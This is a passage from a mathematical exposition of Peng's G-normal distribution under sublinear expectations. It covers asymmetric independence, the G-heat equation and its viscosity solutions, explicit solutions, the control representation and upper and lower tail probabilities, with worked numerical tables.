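| Payoff | One law used for both steps | Two laws fixed in advance | $Y$ independent from $X$ | $X$ independent from $Y$ |
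|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(X^2-Y^2)^2$ | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| $XY^2$ | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| $X^2Y$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| $(X+Y)^3$ | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The sum has the same distribution in both directions because the steps are identically distributed, so exchanging their names changes nothing.

Li and colleagues carry out the same comparison with normal noise. They write each step as $W_i=V_i\varepsilon_i$, where $V_i$ is a volatility known only within the range and $\varepsilon_i$ is standard normal. If each of $V_1,V_2,\varepsilon_1,\varepsilon_2$ is independent from those before it in this order, both volatilities are fixed before any noise appears and the third moment of the sum is exactly 0. If $V_2$ instead comes after $\varepsilon_1$, the upper third moment is $3\cdot3\cdot2/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx7.18$ for volatilities between 1 and 2, and the skew remains in the limit of long sums. Li and colleagues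 also warn against the common practice of simulating such data as blocks of normal observations, each block with its own volatility. These simulations leave out every reactive law, and their average cube stays near zero however many blocks they contain.

### When independence holds in both directions

The two coin steps cannot each be independent from the other, since $XY^2$ would then need two upper expectations, 3 and 0. Hu (2011) proves in *The Independence under Sublinear Expectations* that if two variables are each independent from the other, both have a maximal distribution, unless one is constant or both have a single law. A maximal distribution means that we know a set in which the variable lies but nothing about the probabilities within it, so the upper expectation of a payoff is its highest value on the set.

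The proof computes one quantity in both orders. Suppose the law of $X$ is uncertain. Then some payoff $\varphi(X)\ge0$ has upper expectation 1 and a lower expectation $\epsilon$ below 1. For a number $a$, the upper expectation of $a\,\varphi(X)$ is $k(a)$, where $k(a)=a$ for $a\ge0$ and $k(a)=\epsilon a$ for $a<0$. Take any bounded payoff $\psi(Y)$ and let $m$ be its upper expectation. If $Y$ comes second, the upper expectation of $\varphi(X)\psi(Y)$ is $k(m)$. If $X$ comes second, it is $\hat{\mathbb E}[k(\psi(Y))]$. Independence in both directions therefore gives

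$$\hat{\mathbb E}\big[k(\psi(Y))\big]=k\big(\hat{\mathbb E}[\psi(Y)]\big).$$

We can apply this identity again with $k(\psi(Y))$ in place of $\psi(Y)$, and keep going. After $n$ rounds $\epsilon^n$ has replaced $\epsilon$, and in the limit negative values count for nothing:

$$\hat{\mathbb E}[\psi(Y)^+]=\big(\hat{\mathbb E}[\psi(Y)]\big)^+ .$$

Replacing $\psi$ with $\psi-m$ makes the right-hand side 0, so no law in the set gives any probability to values of $\psi(Y)$ above $m$. The upper expectation of the payoff is therefore the highest value it can take, which defines a maximal distribution. The same argument applies to $X$.

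Two G-normal variables with volatility between 1 and 2 can therefore be independent in one direction only.

### Order in time

The asymmetry looks less strange when the variables have an order in time. Peng remarks that $Y$ is often independent from $X$ when $Y$ occurs after $X$. In *Forward Irrelevance*, de Cooman and Miranda (2007) argue for requiring only this direction. They work in Walley's theory of buying and selling prices, where $X$ is epistemically irrelevant to $Y$ if learning $X$ would not change a person's prices for payoffs that depend on $Y$. Someone who will always learn $X$ first never has to set prices for payoffs that depend on $X$ after seeing $Y$. Requiring irrelevance in that direction too would be a claim about a situation that cannot arise, and de Cooman and Miranda doubt that such a claim has any value.

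Their formula for the joint prices is Peng's nested formula, stated for lower instead of upper expectations. As in Hu's theorem, they find it asymmetric for all models except the linear ones, which have a single law, and the vacuous ones, where only the set of possible values is known.

This agreement arises because the nested formula gives the largest upper expectation compatible with irrelevance. Under any joint law where $X$ follows one of its allowed laws and $Y$, given $X = x$, always follows one of its own, the average of $\varphi(x,Y)$ given $X = x$ is at most $h(x)$, so the overall average is at most $\hat{\mathbb E}[h(X)]$. *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015) describes the corresponding lower expectation as the least committal joint model and ties it to dynamic consistency, the requirement that evaluating a payoff in stages gives the same result as evaluating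 it at once. *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance* (2017), which studies networks of variables that each have a set of laws, describes irrelevance as "almost" stochastic independence, where the conditional laws may differ as long as they stay in the same set. *Pseudo-independence, independence and related limit theorems under sublinear expectations* (2021) defines a related notion through ordinary conditional expectations and compares it with Peng's.

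A definition of independence based on conditioning can accept sets of laws that the nested formula rules out. Cozman (2008), in *Concentration Inequalities and Laws of Large Numbers under Epistemic Irrelevance*, considers a sequence of variables that are 0 or 1, with a set built from three laws. Under the first, every variable is certainly 1. Under the second, they are all 0 with probability 0.1, say, and otherwise all 1. The third makes them independent, each equal to 1 with probability 0.9. If irrelevance is required only for past events to which every law gives positive probability, the requirement never applies to a past that contains a 0, because the first law gives such a past probability zero. The sequence can then remain at 0 forever with probability 0.1, although each variable has at least a 0.9 chance of being 1. Peng's definition rejects this set. For the payoff that is 1 if the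 first two variables are both 0, and 0 otherwise, the nested formula gives $0.1\times0.1=0.01$, whereas the largest expectation over the set is 0.1.

### Does ignorance include reactions?

The chooser who raises the volatility after a move up looks like an adversary, and someone who merely doesn't know the volatility may see no reason to assume one. This objection is sometimes right. Suppose the banker in Peng's ball game fills two boxes before play starts, each with a share of non-yellow balls between 0.4 and 0.5, and let $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ be the draws. The second box's contents cannot depend on the first draw, so $\xi_1\xi_2^2$ averages 0. The nested formula gives $(0.5-0.4)\times0.25=0.025$, which would be correct only if the banker could refill the second box after seeing $\xi_1$.

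*On Independence for Capacities to Fit Ellsberg's Model* (2017) raises this kind of objection about the urns of unknown composition that the economist Daniel Ellsberg used to study attitudes to ambiguity. Its remedy, Fubini independence, keeps the nested formula but applies it only to slice-comonotonic test functions. Roughly, these are functions $\varphi(x,y)$ that rise and fall with $y$ in the same pattern for every $x$. The payoff $xy^2$ is not slice-comonotonic, because it rises with $y^2$ when $x$ is positive and falls when $x$ is negative.

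Strong independence allows no reactions, because it takes the highest average over pairs of laws fixed in advance, as in the third column of the table above. According to de Cooman and colleagues, its justification seems to rely on there being one true product law that we know only partly. That fits the boxes, but they doubt that it fits an expert who says only that news about one variable would not change her view of another. They argue that strong independence can then lead to firmer conclusions than she would accept. It also fits less easily into a theory that starts from expectations, since it refers to the individual laws in the set.

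Epistemic independence, an intermediate notion, requires irrelevance in both directions. For coin steps with finitely many possible sizes, it again gives the non-reactive answer. Given $X$, the step $Y$ must be symmetric around zero, and given $Y$, so must $X$. The signs are then two fair tosses unrelated to the sizes, and the upper third moment of the sum is 0.

The choice between these notions depends on what fixes the second volatility, and when. If it is settled before $X$ is known, the nested formula gives a reserve of 9 against $(X+Y)^3$ when 0 would be enough. In markets the volatility can hardly be settled in advance, because traders respond to recent price changes. Li and colleagues connect the skew of the sum with the leverage effect, the tendency of a share's volatility to rise after its price falls. In the coin model, raising the volatility after a fall is the reverse of the rule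 that gives 9, and it gives an average cube of −9. The choice doesn't matter for normal noise if the payoff is a convex or a concave function of the steps, since Li and colleagues prove that reactive and non-reactive volatilities then give the same upper expectation.

The word "adversary" also suggests more than the model contains, because the volatility in Peng's model may depend on the path but does not respond to anyone's contracts. The same is true of a game devised by Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk, which De Cooman and Hermans (2008) connect with Walley's theory in *Imprecise probability trees*. A player called Reality determines the outcomes one after another, and a player called Sceptic bets on them. The upper price of a payoff is the least starting capital with which Sceptic can be sure to cover it. Reality's possible moves may depend on Reality's own earlier moves but not on Sceptic's.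 The law that looks hostile is the one in the set with the highest average for the payoff at hand, and for $-(X+Y)^3$ it is a different law.

### No learning from the past

Under Peng independence, the data never narrow the volatility range. No matter how many coin steps in a row have had size 1, the upper expectation of the next squared step is still 4. De Cooman and Miranda acknowledge this feature in their own model, where forward irrelevance means that "we aren't learning from the 'past'".

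Ordinary independence has the same feature. Someone who knows that a coin is fair learns nothing about the next toss from the earlier ones. For a statistician who does not know the coin's bias, the tosses are not independent, because each one gives information about the bias they all share. Likewise, someone who believes that the volatility is constant but unknown should not assume Peng independence with the range from 1 to 2. Data can still help to choose the range.

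Some predictions also become firmer with more data. Cozman proves a bound for variables that each lie in an interval of length $B$, if the past is irrelevant to each of them. Applied to mean-free variables, it states that the average of $n$ of them lies within $\varepsilon$ of 0 with probability at least

$$1-2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2/B^2}$$

under every law in the set. The coin steps lie between −2 and 2, so $B=4$. For a thousand steps and $\varepsilon=0.2$ the bound is $1-2e^{-5}$, about 0.987, however the sizes react to earlier steps.

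The objection still applies when volatility persists. If calm days tend to follow calm days, a calm month is good evidence about tomorrow and weak evidence about next year. A range that is the same every day cannot represent this, but the nested calculation can. De Cooman and Hermans attach a separate set of laws to each node of a tree of possible histories, so the range may be narrow after a calm month and wide after a crash. They compute upper expectations backwards from the end of the tree. With ten coin steps of size 1 or 2, there are $2^{1023}$ reactive rules. For a payoff that depends only on the sum of the steps, the backward calculation needs one comparison for each value the sum can have before each step, 189 in all. Peng independence with identical distributions is the special case in which every node has the same set. When the sets vary with the past, the steps no longer have the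 independence and identical distributions from which the G-normal distribution arises.

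## The G-normal law and the equation that defines it

In ordinary probability, a variable $X$ with finite variance is normal with mean zero exactly when

$$aX+bX'\overset{d}{=}\sqrt{a^2+b^2}\,X\qquad\text{for all } a,b\ge 0,$$

where $X'$ is an independent copy of $X$. Adding copies of such a variable changes its scale and nothing else, a property that probabilists call stability. Peng keeps the formula and reads it under a sublinear expectation. A variable is G-normal if it satisfies the formula with his one-directional independence and his notion of identical distribution.

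The coin step $Z$, of unknown size between 1 and 2, fails this test. The upper expectation of $Z^4$ is 16, but that of $\left((Z+Z')/\sqrt2\right)^4$ is 32.

Luo and Jia (2014), in *A note on characterizations of G-normal distribution*, prove that the square root in the formula is the only choice that works when $\hat{\mathbb E}[X^2]$ is larger than the square of $\hat{\mathbb E}[|X|]$. They suppose that $\lambda X+f(\lambda)X'$ has the same distribution as $X$ for every $\lambda$ in some interval around 0, where $f$ is an unspecified nonnegative function. Under that condition, $f(\lambda)=\sqrt{1-\lambda^2}$ and $X$ is G-normal. The result can fail without the condition. For example, if $X$ is known only to lie between −1 and 1, then $\lambda X+(1-|\lambda|)X'$ can also lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so $f(\lambda)=1-|\lambda|$ works too.

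Stability also rules out any uncertainty about the mean. For a fixed $x$, cash translatability gives $\hat{\mathbb E}[x+X']=x+\hat{\mathbb E}[X]$, so the nested formula gives $\hat{\mathbb E}[X+X']=2\,\hat{\mathbb E}[X]$. Stability with $a=b=1$ gives $\hat{\mathbb E}[X+X']=\sqrt2\,\hat{\mathbb E}[X]$, so $\hat{\mathbb E}[X]=0$. The same argument for $-X$ gives $\hat{\mathbb E}[-X]=0$, so $X$ is mean-free.

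### From stability to an equation

Fix a test function $\varphi$ and define

$$u(t,x)=\hat{\mathbb E}\big[\varphi(x+\sqrt t\,X)\big].$$

If $X$ is the percentage change in a share price over a day, $x$ is the change so far and $t$ is the time left in days. The remaining movement $\sqrt t\,X$ has a variance between $t$ and $4t$. The reserve that someone who owes $\varphi$ needs at that moment is $u(t,x)$, and when no time is left, $u(0,x)=\varphi(x)$. We want $u(1,0)=\hat{\mathbb E}[\varphi(X)]$.

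Now split a period of length $t+s$ into a first part of length $s$ and a second of length $t$. By stability $\sqrt{t+s}\,X$ has the same distribution as $\sqrt s\,X+\sqrt t\,X'$. If we hold the first movement at $\sqrt s\,z$, the upper expectation over $X'$ is $u(t,x+\sqrt s\,z)$. The nested formula then gives

$$u(t+s,x)=\hat{\mathbb E}\big[u(t,x+\sqrt s\,X)\big].$$

So the reserve needed now is the upper expectation of the reserve needed at time $s$.

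The volatility bounds enter through the function

$$G(a)=\tfrac12\,\hat{\mathbb E}[aX^2]=\tfrac12\big(\overline\sigma^2a^+-\underline\sigma^2a^-\big),$$

where $a^+$ is the larger of $a$ and 0, and $a^-$ the larger of $-a$ and 0. For volatilities between 1 and 2, $G(a)$ is $2a$ if $a$ is positive and $a/2$ if $a$ is negative. It is also the highest value of $\tfrac12\sigma^2a$ over all volatilities $\sigma$ in the range.

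Suppose for the moment that $u$ is smooth. For small $s$, Taylor's formula gives

$$u(t,x+\sqrt s\,X)=u(t,x)+\partial_xu\,\sqrt s\,X+\tfrac12\,\partial_{xx}u\;s\,X^2+R,\qquad |R|\le C\,s^{3/2}|X|^3,$$

with the derivatives taken at $(t,x)$. Take the upper expectation of both sides.

- The left side becomes $u(t+s,x)$, by the two-stage formula.
- The constant $u(t,x)$ comes out unchanged.
- The term with $\sqrt s\,X$ is a fixed multiple of a mean-free variable, so it has no effect on the result.
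- The term with $X^2$ contributes $s\,G(\partial_{xx}u)$.
- By subadditivity, the remainder $R$ changes the result by at most $C\,s^{3/2}\,\hat{\mathbb E}[|X|^3]$.

Subtracting $u(t,x)$, dividing by $s$ and letting $s$ shrink to zero leaves

$$\partial_tu=G(\partial_{xx}u),\qquad u(0,x)=\varphi(x).$$

This is the G-heat equation. Where the graph of $u$ bends upwards, the equation in the running example is $\partial_tu=2\,\partial_{xx}u$, the heat equation for volatility 2. Where the graph bends downwards, it is $\partial_tu=\tfrac12\,\partial_{xx}u$, the heat equation for volatility 1. If the two volatility bounds are equal, it is the heat equation everywhere. When the lowest variance is positive, the equation is also named after Grigory Barenblatt, who studied it for fluids seeping through porous rock before the G-normal distribution was introduced.

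The distribution of $X$ enters this derivation only through its two variances, because everything of higher order disappears with the remainder.

### Solutions with corners

The derivation assumed that $u$ has a second derivative, but it may not. For example, if volatility can instead range from 0 to 2 and $\varphi(x)=-|x|$, volatility can only lower the average payoff. The highest average therefore comes from volatility 0, so $u(t,x)=-|x|$ for all $t$, and $\partial_{xx}u$ does not exist at $x=0$ for any $t$.

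The mathematicians Michael Crandall and Pierre-Louis Lions solved this kind of problem in the early 1980s with the notion of a viscosity solution. The derivatives of $u$ are replaced by those of smooth functions that touch its graph. Let $\psi$ be smooth, equal to $u$ at one point $(t,x)$ with $t>0$, and at least as large as $u$ everywhere else. At that point we require

$$\partial_t\psi\le G(\partial_{xx}\psi).$$

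For a smooth function that touches $u$ from below, we require the opposite inequality. A continuous function that meets the first requirement is a subsolution, one that meets the second is a supersolution, and a viscosity solution is both. If $u$ is smooth, it touches itself from above and below, so both inequalities apply to $u$ and together they give the equation.

We can check this for $u=-|x|$. No smooth function can touch its sharp peak from below, so there is nothing to verify on that side. From above, the parabola $-kx^2$ touches the peak for any $k>0$ and stays above $u$ close to 0. The parabola does not change with time, so the requirement is $0\le G(-2k)$. If the lowest volatility is 0, then $G(-2k)=0$ and the requirement holds. If it is 1, then $G(-2k)=-k$ and the requirement fails, as it should, because the peak must then smooth out over time.

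The Taylor argument goes through with $\psi$ in place of $u$. Peng's 2007 notes start from the two-stage formula over a short time $\delta$. Since $\psi$ is at least $u$ and the two agree at $(t,x)$,

$$0\le\hat{\mathbb E}\big[\psi(t-\delta,x+\sqrt\delta\,X)-\psi(t,x)\big]\le-\delta\,\partial_t\psi+\delta\,G(\partial_{xx}\psi)+C\delta^{3/2}.$$

Dividing by $\delta$ and letting it tend to zero gives the first requirement, and the same steps from below give the second. So $u$ is a viscosity solution whether or not it is smooth. In the running example, the lowest volatility is positive, so $u$ has all the derivatives the equation needs for $t>0$ and satisfies it in the ordinary sense.

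### Why two variances are enough

For a given $\varphi$, the G-heat equation has only one solution that grows no faster than some power of $x$. This follows from the comparison theorem, by which a subsolution that starts below a supersolution stays below it.

The idea is easiest to see for smooth functions. Suppose that $v$ rises above $w$ somewhere, and consider the point where $v-w$ is largest. At that point $\partial_tv\ge\partial_tw$, since the gap has grown up to then, and $\partial_{xx}v\le\partial_{xx}w$, since the gap has a maximum in $x$. Because $G$ is increasing, $\partial_tv\le G(\partial_{xx}v)\le G(\partial_{xx}w)\le\partial_tw\le\partial_tv$, so these must all be equal. Lowering $v$ by a small amount that increases with time makes one of the inequalities strict, which is a contradiction. The full proof, in Peng's 2010 book, compares $v$ at one point with $w$ at a nearby point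 and penalises the distance between them, so that neither function needs derivatives. The growth condition is necessary because even the ordinary heat equation has solutions that start from zero and then grow very rapidly.

Let $X$ and $Y$ both be G-normal with variances between 1 and 4. For every test function $\varphi$, the functions $\hat{\mathbb E}[\varphi(x+\sqrt t\,X)]$ and $\hat{\mathbb E}[\varphi(x+\sqrt t\,Y)]$ solve the same equation with the same initial condition, so they are equal. Setting $t=1$ and $x=0$ gives $\hat{\mathbb E}[\varphi(X)]=\hat{\mathbb E}[\varphi(Y)]$, so $X$ and $Y$ are identically distributed. The two variances therefore determine a stable distribution, although they do not determine a distribution in general, as the coin step showed.

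It also follows that $X\overset{d}{=}-X$, since $-X$ is G-normal with the same variances. This symmetry is weaker than that of a bell curve, because the set of laws for $X$ contains the mirror image of each of its members but the members themselves can be lopsided.

### Building a variable from the equation

So far we have assumed that a G-normal variable exists. To construct one, we run the argument backwards and start from the equation.

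The definition needs the equation to have a solution for every test function. In the running example, take $\varphi(x)=\cos x$. Its second derivative lies between −1 and 1, so $G(\varphi'')$ lies between $-\tfrac12$ and 2. The function $\cos x-t/2$ is therefore a subsolution and $\cos x+2t$ a supersolution. Perron's method takes the highest of all subsolutions that lie between these two. This function is also a supersolution, and so a solution, because otherwise we could raise it slightly near a point where it fails and get a higher subsolution. Approximation extends the result to every continuous $\varphi$ that grows no faster than a power of $x$.

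Write $u^\varphi$ for the solution that starts from $\varphi$, and define $\hat{\mathbb E}[\varphi(X)]=u^\varphi(1,0)$. This is a sublinear expectation:

- Comparison gives monotonicity.
- Constants solve the equation, so the rule preserves them.
- For $\lambda\ge0$ we have $G(\lambda a)=\lambda G(a)$, so $\lambda u^\varphi$ is the solution that starts from $\lambda\varphi$.
- Since $G(a+b)\le G(a)+G(b)$, the sum $u^\varphi+u^\psi$ is a supersolution that starts from $\varphi+\psi$, so it is at least $u^{\varphi+\psi}$.

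Stability follows from a change of scale. If $u$ solves the equation, so does $u(\lambda t,\,y+\sqrt\lambda\,x)$, because both sides are multiplied by $\lambda$. Hence $\hat{\mathbb E}[\varphi(y+\sqrt\lambda\,X)]=u^\varphi(\lambda,y)$. Let $X'$ be an independent copy of $X$, which the nested formula supplies. The upper expectation of $\varphi(\sqrt t\,X+\sqrt s\,X')$ is found by solving the equation for a time $s$ starting from $\varphi$, and then for a further time $t$ starting from the resulting function. This is the same as solving it for a time $t+s$ starting from $\varphi$, which gives $\hat{\mathbb E}[\varphi(\sqrt{t+s}\,X)]$.

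The equation also gives the correct variances. The solution starting from $\varphi(x)=x^2$ is $x^2+4t$, and the one starting from $-x^2$ is $-x^2-t$. At $t=1$ and $x=0$ these equal 4 and −1, so the upper variance is 4 and the lower variance is 1. The equation also came first historically. Peng added the definition by stability only after his 2006 paper.

### Convex and concave test functions

For many payoffs nobody has to solve a nonlinear equation. Suppose the graph of $\varphi$ bends upwards everywhere, that is, $\varphi$ is convex. Let $v(t,x)$ be the average of $\varphi$ under the normal law with mean $x$ and variance $4t$. It solves the ordinary heat equation $\partial_tv=2\,\partial_{xx}v$, and it is convex in $x$ because it is an average of shifted copies of $\varphi$. So $\partial_{xx}v$ is never negative, $G(\partial_{xx}v)=2\,\partial_{xx}v$, and $v$ solves the G-heat equation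 as well. Since there is only one solution, $u=v$. For a concave $\varphi$ the same argument works with variance $t$. In general,

$$\hat{\mathbb E}[\varphi(X)]=\frac1{\sqrt{2\pi}}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\varphi(\sigma y)\,e^{-y^2/2}\,dy,\qquad \sigma=\begin{cases}\overline\sigma&\text{if }\varphi\text{ is convex},\\ \underline\sigma&\text{if }\varphi\text{ is concave}.\end{cases}$$

The lower expectation of a convex payoff is minus the upper expectation of a concave one, so it uses the lowest volatility. For the running example this gives:

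| Payoff | Lower expectation (volatility 1) | Upper expectation (volatility 2) |
|---|---|---|
| $X^2$ | 1 | 4 |
| $\lvert X\rvert$ | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| $X^4$ | 3 | 48 |
| $X$ if positive, otherwise 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| $X-1$ if positive, otherwise 0 | 0.08 | 0.40 |

Readers can check these against the formula in the preface of Peng's 2010 book, rather than a worked example in its second chapter that misprints the variance where the volatility belongs and would give $X^2$ an upper expectation of 16. In the 2007 notes, the formula for the fourth power has a factor of 6 that should be 3.

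*Responsive Distribution of G-normal Random Variables* (2026) describes how the sublinear expectation reduces to an ordinary one in the convex and concave cases. Peng thinks these cases explain why traders and risk managers get by with normal distributions that their data hardly support. For a convex or concave payoff, a normal law with a well-chosen volatility gives exactly the right reserve. He adds that the practice is risky for people who do not know why it works.

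The risk is real because setting one contract against another can easily produce a payoff that is neither convex nor concave. Suppose a dealer owes the fourth payoff in the table and is owed the fifth. The net debt is 0 below 0, rises to 1 between 0 and 1, and stays at 1 above that, so it bends upwards at 0 and downwards at 1. No constant volatility in the range gives it an average above 0.40. Reserving for the two contracts separately gives a reserve of $0.80-0.08$, or about 0.71 when computed from the unrounded values. The right reserve lies between 0.40 and 0.71, and finding it requires solving the equation.

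### A periodic test function

Closed formulas are rare outside the convex and concave cases. They are usually found by guessing a form for the solution that reduces the G-heat equation to an ordinary differential equation. *Explicit solutions of G-heat equation with a class of initial conditions* (2009) does this for the powers $x^n$, and *Explicit positive solutions to G-heat equations and the application to G-capacities* (2019) does it for a family of positive functions that flatten as they spread.

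The simplest guess is that the solution keeps its shape and only shrinks, $u(t,x)=a(t)H(x)$. Then $a'(t)/a(t)$ must equal $G(H''(x))/H(x)$. One side depends only on $t$ and the other only on $x$, so both are constant. Song (2014), in *A Note On G-normal Distributions*, found the periodic functions that satisfy this condition, and Song (2026), in *A Berry–Esseen Bound of Order (1+log n)/√n for Peng's Central Limit Theorem*, gives them in a rescaled form. For volatilities between 1 and 2 the function is

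$$H(x)=\begin{cases}\sin x,&0\le x\le\pi,\\[2pt]-2\sin\dfrac{x-\pi}{2},&\pi\le x\le3\pi,\end{cases}$$

repeated with period $3\pi$. It looks like a sine wave whose troughs are twice as deep and twice as wide as its humps. On a hump, $H''=-\sin x$ is negative, so $G(H'')=\tfrac12H''=-\tfrac12H$. In a trough, $H''=\tfrac12\sin\frac{x-\pi}2$ is positive, so $G(H'')=2H''=\sin\frac{x-\pi}2$, which is again $-\tfrac12H$. Therefore

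$$\hat{\mathbb E}\big[H(x+\sqrt t\,X)\big]=e^{-t/2}H(x).$$

The upper expectation after one unit of time is $e^{-1/2}\approx0.61$ starting from the top of a hump, where $H=1$, and about −1.21 starting from the bottom of a trough.

No constant volatility can match this. For a start at $x=\pi$, where a hump meets a trough and $H=0$, the upper expectation is 0 at every horizon. Under a constant volatility between 1 and 2, the average at $t=1$ is at most about −0.08. Over long horizons, a constant volatility spreads the position evenly over the whole cycle, so the average approaches the mean of $H$ over a cycle, $-2/\pi$, or about −0.64. The highest average comes from volatility 1 on the humps and 2 in the troughs. A path spends time in each stretch in inverse proportion to the variance there, so the humps, with area 2, count in full and the troughs, with area 8, count for a quarter, and the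 two cancel.

The same function shows that a solution can lack a continuous third derivative. At $x=\pi$ the values of $H$, $H'$ and $H''$ match from both sides, but the third derivative is 1 on the left and $\tfrac14$ on the right. Since the solution is a shrinking copy of $H$, the jump persists for all time. It comes from the corner of $G$ at zero, where the slope of $G$ changes by a factor of four. The third derivative has to change by the inverse factor for $\partial_tu$ to stay smooth. The ordinary heat equation, by contrast, immediately makes any bounded starting function infinitely differentiable.

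Song's 2026 paper proves that if $\varphi$ is bounded with slopes of at most $L$ and the lowest volatility is positive, the second derivative exists at every time $t>0$ and its slope is at most $4\overline\sigma^2L/(\pi\underline\sigma^4t)$, or about $5.1\,L/t$ in the running example. Peng had relied on a weaker estimate by Nikolai Krylov. Song's estimate improves the known rate of convergence in the central limit theorem.

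In his 2014 note, Song used the periodic functions to settle which sums of independent G-normal variables are G-normal. Independent normal variables always have a normal sum, whatever their variances. For G-normal variables, this holds only if the ratio of highest to lowest volatility is the same for both. Adding a variable with volatility between 3 and 6 to $X$ gives a G-normal sum, since that variable behaves like $X$ over a period nine times as long. Adding ordinary normal noise with volatility 1 does not. The sum then has variances between 2 and 5, but its volatility is fixed during the part of the movement that comes from the noise, whereas the volatility of a G-normal variable with those variances could vary throughout.

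The proof uses periodic functions, each matched to one ratio. Over long horizons, a function's upper expectation tends to zero only under its matching ratio. If the sum were G-normal, its function would have to match a ratio of $\sqrt{5/2}\approx1.58$. But when $X$ comes last, with its ratio of 2, the upper expectation converges to a positive value. So a measurement of $X$ with ordinary normal error is not G-normal, even if the size of the error is known exactly.

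## Which probability laws a G-normal variable allows

The G-heat equation gives the highest average of any test function without specifying any of the laws behind it. The normal laws with variance between 1 and 4, which the notation $\mathcal N(0,[1,4])$ suggests, are only some of those laws. In *Comparing the G-Normal Distribution to its Classical Counterpart*, Bayraktar and Munk (2014) call the reading that allows only these normal laws "usually incorrect" for G-normal vectors. Fu and Lang (2026) model radio noise as G-normal in *Energy Detection for Cognitive Radio with Distributional Uncertainty and Signal Variety*, and still warn readers against this reading.

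In the running example, $X$ must allow some laws that are not normal. Every normal law with mean zero gives probability 1/2 to values above zero, and its third moment, the average of the cube, is 0. For $X$, the upper probability of a value above zero is 2/3, and the upper third moment is almost 4.

### Brownian motion with a changing volatility

Let $W$ be an ordinary Brownian motion with volatility 1, and cut one unit of time into many short intervals. At the start of each interval, someone picks a volatility between 1 and 2, knowing the path so far but nothing of what comes next. The position then moves by that volatility times the movement of $W$ over the interval. As the intervals shrink, the final position approaches the stochastic integral $\int_0^1\sigma_s\,dW_s$, where $\sigma_s$ is the volatility in force at time $s$. Denis and colleagues proved that

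$$\hat{\mathbb E}[\varphi(X)]=\sup_{\sigma}E\Big[\varphi\Big(\int_0^1\sigma_s\,dW_s\Big)\Big],$$

where the supremum runs over all adapted volatilities with values between 1 and 2. This is the control representation of $X$. The laws that $X$ allows are the laws of these end-points, together with any law that a sequence of them approaches. Li and Li (2022), in *G-capacity under degenerate case and its application*, give the same description for whole paths, which the G-expectation for processes needs.

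A constant volatility makes the end-point normal, so the set contains the normal laws with volatility between 1 and 2. It also contains their mixtures, because the volatility can depend on the path's first tiny movements, which serve as a random draw.

It is tempting to describe the set by its effect on convex payoffs. Every law in it gives a convex payoff an average between those under $N(0,1)$ and $N(0,4)$. But some laws that satisfy all these bounds are not in the set. Take the normal law with volatility 1.5 and move the small amount of probability between $-0.01$ and $0.01$ onto the single point 0. The averages of convex payoffs barely change, so they stay within the bounds. However, no law of $X$ can give positive probability to a single point, since the volatility never falls below 1 and keeps spreading the position out until the end. (Li and Li cite the proof of this for any positive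 lowest volatility.)

### When to switch

The G-heat equation also tells us which volatility to choose. Let $u$ be its solution for a test function $\varphi$, and suppose that at time $s$ the position is $x$, so that a period $1-s$ remains. Follow the number $u(1-s,x)$ along the path. Over a short interval of length $\delta$ with volatility $\sigma$, Taylor's formula gives its average change as about

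$$\delta\Big(\tfrac12\sigma^2\,\partial_{xx}u-\partial_tu\Big)=\delta\Big(\tfrac12\sigma^2\,\partial_{xx}u-G(\partial_{xx}u)\Big)\le0 ,$$

because $G(a)$ is the highest value of $\tfrac12\sigma^2a$ over the range. The number starts at $u(1,0)$ and ends at $\varphi$ of the final position. Since its average never rises, no adapted volatility can give $\varphi$ an average above $u(1,0)$. If the volatility always attains the highest value in $G$, the average stays level and the bound is reached. That happens with

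$$\sigma^*(s,x)=\begin{cases}2,&\partial_{xx}u(1-s,x)>0,\\[2pt]1,&\partial_{xx}u(1-s,x)<0.\end{cases}$$

Avellaneda and colleagues described this rule for option prices, and control theorists call it bang-bang control. Where the second derivative is zero, the choice of volatility makes no difference.

The rule depends on the curvature of the solution $u$, which can differ from that of the payoff $\varphi$ at the same position. Long before the end, the bends in $\varphi$ are smoothed together in $u$, and they reappear only as the end approaches. If $\varphi$ is convex, $u$ is convex at all times, so the rule never switches and the result is the normal law with volatility 2.

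### The probability of exceeding a level

Let $r$ be a level, and let $u(t,x)$ be the upper probability that $x+\sqrt t\,X$ exceeds it. The payoff jumps from 0 to 1 at $r$, so we approach it by ever steeper continuous payoffs. Peng and Zhou (2019), in *A hypothesis-testing perspective on the G-normal distribution theory*, solve the equation by noting that only the distance to $r$ relative to $\sqrt t$ can matter, so that $u(t,x)=f(y)$ with $y=(x-r)/\sqrt t$. The G-heat equation then becomes an equation in one variable:

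$$-\tfrac12\,y\,f'(y)=G\big(f''(y)\big).$$

Since $f$ increases with $y$, the left side is positive for $y<0$ and negative for $y>0$. The curve therefore bends upwards below the level and downwards above it, and the best volatility is 2 below $r$ and 1 above. On each side the equation is linear, with solution

$$f'(y)=A\,e^{-y^2/2\overline\sigma^2}\ \text{ for }y\le0,\qquad f'(y)=A\,e^{-y^2/2\underline\sigma^2}\ \text{ for }y\ge0 .$$

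The constant $A$ is the same on both sides because the slope cannot jump. As $f$ rises from 0 to 1 in total, $A=2/\big(\sqrt{2\pi}\,(\overline\sigma+\underline\sigma)\big)$. Evaluating $f$ at $t=1$, $x=0$ gives, for every $r\ge0$,

$$c(X>r)=\frac{2\,\overline\sigma}{\overline\sigma+\underline\sigma}\;\Phi\!\left(-\frac r{\overline\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. This is the tail of the widest normal law times a factor, which is 4/3 in the running example. Peng, Yang and Yao (2018), in *Improving Value-at-Risk prediction under model uncertainty*, had already used the formula, without the derivation, in forecasting financial losses.

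The lower probability follows by applying the formula to the opposite event, and it is $2\underline\sigma/(\overline\sigma+\underline\sigma)$ times the tail of the narrowest normal law. For volatility between 1 and 2:

| Level $r$ | Probability of $X>r$ under the normal laws | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.159 to 0.309 | 0.106 | 0.411 |
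| 2 | 0.023 to 0.159 | 0.015 | 0.212 |
| 3 | 0.0013 to 0.067 | 0.0009 | 0.089 |
| 3.29 | 0.0005 to 0.050 | 0.0003 | 0.067 |

At 3.29 the widest normal law leaves 5 per cent above the level, and the G-normal variable allows 6.7 per cent.

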